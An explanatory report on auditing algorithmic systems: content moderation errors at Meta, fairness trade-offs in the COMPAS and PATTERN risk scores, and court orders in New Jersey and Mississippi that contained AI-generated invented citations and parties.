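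On 10 October Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring Bolsonaro. It alleged in this and later filings that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also pointed to comments that Meta's translation tool had changed, such as "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!"), which the tool rendered as "Flávio future president!!" The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's.

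Morales (2026) reports in *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* that Meta denied bias and blamed technical errors. Meta attributed about 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts to court orders, and admitted a one-hour shutdown of adverts and a fault in counting views.

On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It found Meta's first response insufficient, and on 19 October gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta listed 17 measures, including a promise to have a person review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and also complained of unfair treatment. Federal prosecutors brought a separate civil suit against Meta over account restrictions. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with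 51.8% of valid votes, and by early November the electoral court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation that they were technical. Both could be right, because a technical fault can affect one side far more than the other. For example, a fraud filter might react to a type of advert that only one campaign uses.

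The campaigns' lists of incidents can't settle the question either, because each side looked for errors that hurt it. To test for unequal treatment, an independent evaluator would need to take random samples of acceptable posts and adverts from each campaign and its supporters, then compare the share of each sample that Meta restricted, leaving out restrictions ordered by courts. Translations would need a separate test, because a tool that reverses the meaning of a comment does harm without removing anything.

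### The suspension of the No Kings account

The American protest coalition No Kings held a national day of action on 17 October to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for around 90 minutes, and administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta's communications chief first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected a tool based on the AI model Claude reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly suspended the account.

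The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, concluded that Meta's "mistake-prevention systems" should have caught this error. It asked why No Kings was not in the company's cross-check programme, which can guarantee human review before Meta restricts an important civic account. It also considered the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts a breakdown and thought they should have gone to expert reviewers.

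A random sample of removals would almost certainly have missed this suspension, which was one decision among millions. An error rate that weights every removal equally would barely change even if Meta suspended each national protest group for an afternoon. The platform therefore needs a second measure for accounts and periods in which a mistake could affect an election. It could check every restriction on those accounts and report how many were wrong and how long each lasted.

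According to the Board, Meta does not publish figures that would show whether its election work succeeds. The Board had asked for such figures after failures around Brazil's 2022 election. Meta often reports how many adverts it stored or accounts it removed, but these totals measure activity rather than success, since accounts removed by mistake also add to the count.

### Harmful posts that stay up

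Platforms also fail when they don't act on harmful posts. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country, after people had spread hatred of them on Facebook for years. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese. Facebook's translation tool turned a post calling for the killing of Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". In 2018 the company apologised for its role in "offline violence" there, according to The Decoder.

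A platform that rarely checks posts in Burmese will wrongly remove very few of them. If it reported only the accuracy of its removals, it could appear to moderate Burmese posts carefully. Only a sample of the posts it left up, labelled by people who understand the language and the local situation, could reveal the problem.

During the Brazilian election, Meta left up 14 posts that urged employers to dismiss workers over their vote, until a labour judge in São Paulo ordered their removal (The Rio Times, *Brazil Court Orders Meta to Remove 14 Posts*, 2026). Outsiders can also test for missed violations by planting them. Amnesty International (2026) submitted test adverts to Facebook from London and found that the company's review failed to catch election disinformation. The researchers scheduled the adverts for a future date so they could cancel them before anyone saw them. Such tests can show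 that some violations get past review, but not how many real violations a platform misses.

Two rulings on 17 September 2026 concerned deepfakes, videos in which AI makes people appear to do or say things they never did. One ruling dealt with a video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to make an inflammatory remark about refugees. She and another user reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, and nobody reviewed it after they appealed. The album containing the video drew more than 5,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

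When the Board raised the case, Meta looked at the video and decided that it broke no rule. A majority of the Board disagreed and ordered the video removed as hate speech against refugees, while a minority thought it attacked the councillor's supposed views and was political speech. In an accuracy test, leaving the video up would have counted as correct if Meta's staff had labelled it, but as a false negative if the Board's majority had.

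The other video mocked a young Muslim health campaigner by showing her exercising and eating junk food while giving advice she had never given. Meta explains in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) that it left the video up because its rule on manipulated images did not cover fabricated conduct. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Board overturned this decision too and called the rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

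Measuring a model against a rule cannot show that the rule is too narrow. A platform should therefore give some sampled posts to people outside the company, including members of the groups the posts target, and ask whether leaving each post up was acceptable. Their answers would show where the rule and the model together fail people, but would not be counted as model errors.

### The review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation

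*Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, published in September 2022, provides the clearest evidence that one platform can make opposite errors in two languages. Meta commissioned the report from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, after the Oversight Board recommended an independent review. It examines moderation during that month's violence in Israel and Gaza.

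BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and more often left up violating content in Hebrew. Meta's systems also proactively detected potential violations at much higher rates in Arabic, partly because the company had a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR found no intention to discriminate, but concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share information about their experiences.

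The review traced some errors to the way Meta produced its labels. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for more common dialects. Reviewers who did not understand the dialect had helped to label the training data, so their mistakes could reappear in the model. In another case, a contractor copied terms from an American sanctions list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. As a result, Instagram hid search results for #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques.

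A higher removal rate in Arabic could result from a higher share of posts that broke the rules, so it would not by itself prove bias. BSR's conclusion is stronger because it concerned wrong decisions as well as removals. However, the published review gives the direction of the differences but not the underlying error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how large the differences are.

Meta agreed to many of BSR's recommendations and built a Hebrew classifier. In October 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was not yet using it on Instagram comments because it did not have enough data. According to the newspaper, Meta normally hid comments when its systems were at least 80% certain that they were hostile, but after Hamas attacked Israel it temporarily lowered the threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. Even with the same model, the lower threshold would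 have hidden more hostile comments and more acceptable ones. Error rates measured before the change would no longer apply, so the platform should measure them again whenever it changes a threshold.

### How language models handle dialects and languages

Newer models might understand dialects that older classifiers misread. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos tested this in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) by asking three language models to rate how toxic posts were. The posts covered 60 varieties from ten language groups, and the researchers produced many of them by rewriting the same content in different dialects. A consistent model would give each version the same rating. The models' ratings varied between dialects, but their greatest weakness was disagreement with human raters.

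Rewriting a post in another dialect while keeping its content the same isolates the effect of dialect, which testing on a random sample cannot do. But the rewrite may sound unnatural to people who speak the dialect, so a platform would need both tests. It should also choose its labellers carefully. Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that people were less likely to label a tweet in African American English as offensive when they knew which dialect it was in. A model that matched labels from people without that information would look accurate while repeating their misunderstandings.

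Models can also misjudge who is speaking. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) tested five models on slurs that LGBTQ people use among themselves without hostility. The models performed worst on texts that appeared to come from members of the group the slur targets, the people whom rules against slurs are supposed to protect.

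*HateDay* (2025), by Tonneau and colleagues, comes closest to the sampling method that platforms should use. The researchers took a random sample of all tweets posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had people label them for hate speech. Publicly available detection models did much worse on these tweets than on the usual academic test sets, especially in non-European languages. Those test sets tend to contain far more hate speech than real posts do, and fewer of the rude but not hateful posts that models misclassify as hate speech.

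All of these studies tested models that are now old, and current language models may do much better, so the findings are weak evidence about the error rate of Meta's present systems. The studies' methods still apply, and a platform that has replaced its reviewers with a newer model could run the same tests within weeks.

### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms publish

The Oversight Board has asked Meta for more data on its enforcement, and Meta has responded by pointing to the reports it publishes for regulators. In the EU, Article 15 of the DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year. They must describe their automated systems and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Very large platforms must report every six months and, under Article 42, break these indicators down by the official languages of EU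 member states.

Article 15 does not define accuracy or error, and the choice of definition can change the result greatly. The model that screened one billion posts could have any of the error rates below. The last row assumes that 5% of people appeal when the platform wrongly removes their posts, and that 80% of those appeals succeed.

| Possible definition of the "error rate" | Result |
|---|---|
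| Acceptable posts that the platform removed | 0.1% |
| All posts that the model classified wrongly | 0.11% |
| Violations that the model missed | 10% |
| Removals that were wrong | 53% |
| Removals that the platform reversed after an appeal | 2.1% |

A platform could truthfully report that it reversed 2.1% of its automated removals even if more than half of those removals were wrong. Making appeals harder would lower this rate further without improving the model. Meta's early reports under the EU's Digital Services Act used this reversal rate as a measure of error.

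The European Commission has since introduced a common template, and platforms had to start collecting data for it in July 2025. The template makes the figures easier to find and put side by side, but fair comparisons also require platforms to sample and label posts in similar ways. Article 15 does not require platforms to sample the posts they left up. Even with identical methods, a platform with strict rules on rudeness would probably have a higher error rate than one that removed only spam, because rudeness is harder to judge.

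A platform's own records don't always agree with each other. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared the first 100 days of entries in the EU's database of moderation decisions with the platforms' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all for X. Ranking platforms by their published error rates is therefore unwise. The rates are more useful for following one platform over time, or for comparing its errors across languages, as long as its method and rules stay the same.

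Article 42 requires platforms to break down their error rates only by the official languages of EU member states. Arabic is not one of these, although millions of people in the EU speak it. A platform can therefore comply without publishing a separate error rate for Arabic, a language in which BSR found that Meta was removing too much content.

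## Testing court risk scores for accuracy and fairness

The choice of error rate matters even more in the courts, where a risk score can be fair to Black and white defendants by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. An assurer needs to understand how the two measures are related before writing a justice claim for a score, and to check whether the court's data can support either.

### How developers build a score and where courts use it

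Developers usually start with the records of thousands of past defendants. They look for facts that were more common among people whom the police later rearrested, such as being young or having many previous convictions, and give each fact a weight. The weights that apply to a new defendant add up to a raw score, and the developers group raw scores into bands.

COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now equivant), is the best-known example. Its full formula is secret. In Broward County, Florida, most people answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the software gave them several scores from 1 to 10. It labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The scores are ranks within a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

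Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Elsewhere, scores help officials decide who can enter drug treatment, how closely to supervise someone, or when a prisoner can leave early. Pennsylvania and Virginia have allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing if the sentence stays within the usual guidelines, and Wisconsin's supreme court has allowed judges there to consider COMPAS scores. A score may be accurate enough for deciding whether to offer someone treatment but too crude for deciding whether to keep them in jail.

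### The 2016 dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

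| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate: medium or high score among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low score among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: new arrest among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

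ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. It relied on precision, which was about the same for Black and white defendants, so a judge who saw a medium or high score could draw roughly the same conclusion about either. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as predictions of reoffending, which raised the false positive rates.

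Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the same data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants, as Northpointe's defenders had argued. But the gaps in error rates between the two groups remained large even when only scores above 7 counted as predictions of reoffending, so ProPublica's choice of cut-off had not created them.

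ProPublica also wrongly concluded, in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, that a white defendant with a medium or high score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own data, 59% of white defendants with such a score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. ProPublica had relied on the likelihood ratio, which divides the share of reoffenders with a medium or high score by the share of other defendants with one. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. It measures how much a score should change the estimate of a defendant's risk, but the estimates for the two groups started from different base rates.

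Precision, the measure that Northpointe preferred, was lower for women than for men. ProPublica found that 61% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. A judge who read scores the same way for both would overestimate the risk from women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the measures are linked by arithmetic. Suppose a court scores *N* people, and a share *p* of them would reoffend. The score correctly flags *pN* × (1 − false negative rate) people. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would not reoffend gives

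false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate).

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the example below, both groups have a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
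| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

A court could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 160 more people in group B who would not reoffend. That would harm them without helping anyone in group A, and precision in group B would fall to 39%. The court could instead raise the cut-off for group A, but would then miss more of that group's reoffenders.

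The formula also shows how much of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County came from the difference in base rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, white defendants' lower base rate alone would have given them a false positive rate of about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Their actual rate was 23%, mainly because COMPAS also missed a larger share of the white defendants who reoffended.

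Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns scores that give a probability, and three conditions that people might want such a score to meet:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

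All three conditions can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, where *x* is the average score of people in the group who reoffend and *y* is the average score of those who do not. Unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0), this rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must then be the same too.

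These results do not establish which measure a court should prefer. One good argument against relying on false positive rates alone is that they depend on whom the police bring to court. If the police arrested another 500 people from group A who posed no risk, and the score rated them all low, the group's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20%, even though everyone wrongly flagged before would still be wrongly flagged.

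But precision alone does not measure what happens to people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova worked out the effect of a policy that gives everyone flagged a longer penalty. If a court kept every flagged defendant in jail for 30 extra days, the COMPAS error rates would lead to unequal jail time. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants, and equal precision would not reduce that difference.

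### Using arrests to measure offending

All of these figures count new arrests, as tests of the PSA do. Suppose 1,000 people return to each of two neighbourhoods and 400 in each commit another crime. If the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, the recorded base rates will be 20% and 10%. A score perfectly calibrated for arrest will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, even though people in both reoffend at the same rate.

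Both sides in the COMPAS dispute tested the scores against arrests, so neither could have detected this fault. Some of the difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% may reflect policing. If Black and white defendants in fact reoffended at the same rate, the theorem would not rule out a score that was fair on every measure, but developers would need better data on offending to build or test one.

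An assurer can repeat the tests with a different outcome measure to see whether the findings change. Arrests for serious violence probably depend less on where officers patrol than arrests for drug possession do. Convictions exclude people who were arrested without enough evidence, but they depend on prosecutors' choices and defendants' willingness to plead guilty. If the gap between groups shrinks sharply with either measure, the assurance case should not present the original gap as a difference in behaviour.

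Mistakes in assembling records matter too. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample of 400 cases. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a larger mistake by keeping some people with less than two years of follow-up if they reoffended, but dropping similar people who did not. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

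The correction hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. But by Chouldechova's formula, the lower base rate would reduce precision for all defendants from 61% to about 52%, which means that almost half of those with a medium or high score had no new arrest.

### Missing outcomes for detained defendants

A court can be very unsure of the true base rate of rearrest because it doesn't know how many detained defendants would have been rearrested if released. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and the police rearrest 140 of those released, or 20%. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 300 detained defendants would have been rearrested, to 44%, if all of them would have been.

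The range is wider for any group that judges detain more often. If they detain 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, for example, outcomes are missing for twice as large a share of Black defendants. A validation that leaves out detained people, like the one in New Mexico, can test how well the score works among people whom judges release, but not among everyone who comes before the court.

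An assurer can learn more where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would have jailed. Researchers can use the recorded outcomes of those people to test whether a score would have chosen better than the strict judges did, without guessing what jailed defendants would have done.

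### Comparing scores with human predictions

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which makes the strongest case for scores over unaided judges. They trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. From the defendants whom lenient judges had released, the algorithm then picked the riskiest for hypothetical detention until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. Its choices would have prevented more failures than the stricter judges' choices.

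They also simulated a policy for the whole city, which required them to estimate outcomes for detained defendants. The algorithm could have reduced failures by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures. "Failure" mainly meant missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released did not return to court.

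A well-built score can therefore find risks that judges miss, and in the simulations these gains came with smaller racial disparities in jail. But the researchers tested their own algorithm, trained on a very large set of local cases, and assumed that judges would follow it, so the results provide little evidence about commercial scores that courts buy from elsewhere.

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found, by contrast, that COMPAS was no more accurate than people recruited online. The participants read short descriptions of Broward County defendants, with details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Their pooled judgements were correct for 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The participants did not know the defendants' race, but like COMPAS they had a higher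 false positive rate for Black defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the developer of COMPAS, objected that the researchers had wrongly described the tool as using 137 inputs. Most of those items identify a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company also criticised the lack of an independent validation sample. The first objection corrects the description of COMPAS but does not affect its measured accuracy. A score based on only a few inputs is even less likely to contain much information that an attentive stranger would lack.

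The experiment was unusually easy for its human participants, however, because they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. A judge may never hear what happened to a defendant. When Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), removing this feedback made people less accurate. For violent crime, which 11% of the defendants went on to commit, participants without feedback were right about 60% of the time. COMPAS was right about 89% of the time, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime.

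The human baseline in an assurance case should be the judges who will use the score, deciding their usual cases with their usual information. The comparison should report false positives and false negatives as well as overall accuracy.

### Scoring errors in the federal prison tool

The US government publishes unusually detailed tests of PATTERN, the risk score it uses in federal prisons. A 2018 law, the First Step Act, lets eligible prisoners earn time credits towards earlier release or a move to home confinement. People whose risk stays minimum or low can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days, while others earn 10. Prisoners with a medium or high risk level must petition the warden before using their credits.

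PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, with one scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending in each case. It adds up points for 15 factors, some of which a prisoner can change, such as whether they have completed a programme. The Justice Department developed it quickly to meet a deadline set by Congress, and a government shutdown left less time than planned.

In 2020 two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, examined the data and code. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists what they found. Three sets of points and one cut-off had been misprinted in official documents. There were also deeper errors in the data from which the developers calculated the weights:

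- They measured age at release, although prison staff measure it at the time of the assessment.
- They counted people who had joined a programme as having completed it.
- They counted each day of work in the prison industries scheme as a separate completed work programme.

Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 weights. About 11% of men and 10% of women moved to a different risk level, and WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022) reports that about 14,000 prisoners had been in the wrong category. The most consequential changes were across the line between low and medium risk, where 2,337 men had been wrongly placed on the low-risk side and 2,793 on the medium-risk side.

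Staff made further errors when they calculated scores by hand. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the recorded risk level differed from the computer-calculated one for more than 20% of prisoners. The Bureau of Prisons has since automated the calculation.

The usual test of accuracy had not revealed these problems. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, so guessing would give 50%. The faulty version of PATTERN achieved 77% to 79%, well above the 64% that ProPublica calculated for COMPAS with a similar measure. A tool can rank people fairly well overall and still put thousands in the wrong category. An assurer should therefore independently recalculate scores from a sample of prisoners' original records and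 compare the results with what the prison recorded.

### Racial differences in PATTERN

The government introduced a corrected version, PATTERN 1.3, in May 2022. Before the launch, the Justice Department acknowledged that the new version "will neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues" (Connecticut Public, 2022). The attorney general also changed the cut-offs between risk levels. The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022) explains that officials hoped the new cut-offs would let more people earn early release and reduce the effects of racial disparities.

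The most recent official test is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The figures below are for men. They count any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years as reoffending, and a medium or high risk level as a prediction of it.

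| | Base rate | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 72% | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 50% | 66% | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 42% | 66% | 23% | 39% |
| Native American | 72% | 83% | 41% | 25% |
| Asian | 28% | 67% | 12% | 37% |

PATTERN's precision also differs by race, so Northpointe's defence of COMPAS does not work here. A medium or high rating was less accurate for Black men than for white men, and Black men who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely as their white counterparts to receive one. Chouldechova's formula can separate the effect of lower precision from the other causes of this gap in false positive rates. If precision for Black men had been 72%, with the same base rate and false negative rate, their false positive rate would have been about 30%. Their higher base rate and lower false negative rate would account for the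 rest of the gap.

The results for women are harder to explain by base rates. Black women reoffended less often than white women (27% versus 34%), yet the general scale rated a slightly larger share of them medium or high risk (21% versus about 20%).

The National Institute of Justice also compared people with the same score. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to reoffend, and Black women 7.9 points less likely than white women, so PATTERN overestimated their risk. It underestimated the risk for Native American men by 12.5 points. On the violence scale, however, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence. Making the same adjustment for race on both scales would therefore reduce one error and increase the other. Any adjustment by race would also invite a constitutional challenge.

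The overestimate for Black men has grown. The test found no significant difference for men released in 2014 and 2015, then a difference of about two points for those released in 2016 and three for 2017. The cause is unclear. The weights may have become outdated, or policing may have changed, and the follow-up for the 2019 group included the pandemic.

GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit for Congress, confirmed that version 1.3 was still in use and that the differences persisted. Researchers were considering whether to replace arrests with convictions as the outcome, but did not yet know whether they could get the data. The Bureau of Prisons had announced this work in September 2023.

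A prisoner's score can also depend on what the prison offers. Completing any of ten programmes and one other activity can lower it, but when GAO examined 16 prisoners' files, ten had waited more than two years for at least one programme. Sixteen files are too few to estimate how common such waits are. A prisoner who wants to take a course but can't get a place may keep a higher score than someone in a prison with more teachers.

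Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) tested PATTERN in a journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*. Peer review adds some scrutiny, but Labrecque and Hester were also the government's consultants, so a test by a separate team would be more convincing. The data also need updating, because everyone in the 2024 test had left prison before PATTERN came into use, and the consultants worked out afterwards what their scores would have been. People released under version 1.3 in 2022 have now been out for more than three years, so the government can test the scores that prisoners actually received.

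### Deciding which error matters more

None of these tests can determine where to put the cut-off. Suppose that wrongly leaving someone alone is *k* times as bad as wrongly flagging them. Flagging a person whose risk is *r* has an expected cost of 1 − *r*, and leaving them alone has an expected cost of *kr*. Flagging is therefore the less costly choice when

*r* > 1/(1 + *k*).

Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. These estimates would put the cut-off for detention at 28% and about 6%. If needless detention were twice as bad as a missed offence, the cut-off would be 67%. The same defendant with a 40% risk would be detained under the first two cut-offs and released under the third.

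An assurer can also work backwards from an existing cut-off to find how it weighs the two kinds of error. Among men scored on PATTERN's general scale, 31% of those rated low risk and 59% of those rated medium risk reoffended. The risk at the cut-off between the two groups is probably between these figures. If so, by the formula, the government is treating a missed reoffender as between 0.7 and 2.2 times as bad as a person wrongly rated medium or high. If officials would find a ratio in that range hard to defend, they should move the cut-off.

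The right ratio depends on the decision. When a high score leads to jail, a false positive deprives someone of their liberty, so the justice claim should include a limit on the difference between groups' false positive rates. If a high score leads to an offer of drug treatment instead, a false negative may do more harm, because someone who needed help does not get it. The assurer should check calibration in both cases, since a judge or official will interpret a given score the same way for everyone. The seriousness of the predicted event also matters, because a predicted arrest for shoplifting is a much weaker reason to detain someone than a predicted assault.

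Developers have no special authority to set this ratio, but a court may let them set it by adopting a supplier's "low", "medium" and "high" labels. Judges have authority over their own cases, but if each chose a different ratio, a defendant's freedom would depend on which judge was on duty. A legislature is better placed to set the policy, within constitutional limits. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court described liberty before trial as the norm and detention as a carefully limited exception, which is a reason to give false positives considerable weight.

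For PATTERN, Congress required the four risk levels and the attorney general approved the cut-offs. The responsibility is clear, but the attorney general also heads the department that prosecutes federal crimes and runs the prisons, so outsiders should examine the reasons for the choice. Before approving a cut-off, the responsible body should publish how many people in each group would be wrongly flagged or missed under several possible cut-offs, and hear from victims, defence lawyers and people who have been detained. If no one with authority has chosen the cut-off, the assurer should mark the justice claim as unfinished, even if the supplier's default passes every statistical test.

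## Checking generative AI used by judges and court staff

Courts can test the risk scores that judges use against thousands of past cases. Judges and their staff now also use generative AI to write text such as summaries and draft orders. Courts can test these tools too, but a tool that is usually right may still put a made-up precedent in the order that decides someone's case. Someone therefore has to check each document as well as the tool.

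### From transcription to proposing an outcome

Checking generally gets harder as the output comes closer to the decision.

| Use | A serious error | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The word "not" disappears from a witness's answer | Important passages against the recording; error rates for different accents and poor sound |
| Summary | One side's best argument is missing | The summary against a list of arguments that someone made from the full documents |
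| Legal research | A case does not exist, is no longer good law or does not support the point | Each case in an authoritative database, and a separate search for cases that favour the other side |
| Drafting | The order relies on evidence that nobody submitted | Every authority, quotation and fact, and whether the judge agrees with each reason |
| Proposing an outcome | A legally irrelevant fact changes the result | The same case with irrelevant facts altered, and the judge's own view, written down beforehand |

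Developers usually report transcript quality as a word error rate, which is the number of words the tool replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number spoken. At a rate of 2%, the transcript of a 10,000-word hearing contains about 200 errors. Most will be harmless, so an evaluator should separately count errors in names, dates, amounts and negatives.

The table is only a rough guide to risk. Even a summary, which may seem like clerical help, determines which arguments the judge considers if the judge reads nothing else. For this reason the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires judges in England and Wales to read the underlying documents themselves.

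### Two American orders with invented material

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case against the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix. The opinion attributed to the defendants statements they had not made, and to court decisions quotations they did not contain. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, it also stated that claims in some earlier cases had been allowed to proceed when the judges had dismissed them. Defence lawyers listed the mistakes in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

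On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order listed 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations by four people who, an appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist". The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court replaced the order with a corrected version backdated to 20 July and removed the original from the public docket.

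That October, Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was involved. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His chambers already banned this, but he had told staff only verbally. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information about the case. Both judges wrote that their chambers had mistakenly issued an early draft before the usual review.

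If so, the review never took place. A court could prevent this by refusing to publish any order without a signed record of the review. Neals instead put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. A written ban is clearer, but the intern had already broken the verbal ban and the law school's policy. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. Staff cannot print a case that does not exist, so this should expose invented precedents, but a reviewer would still have to check the case file to find an invented plaintiff or declaration.

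The corrected Mississippi order still cited a nonexistent decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, according to Arrington (2026) in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction that Judge Wingate had later issued and ordered a different judge to take over. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

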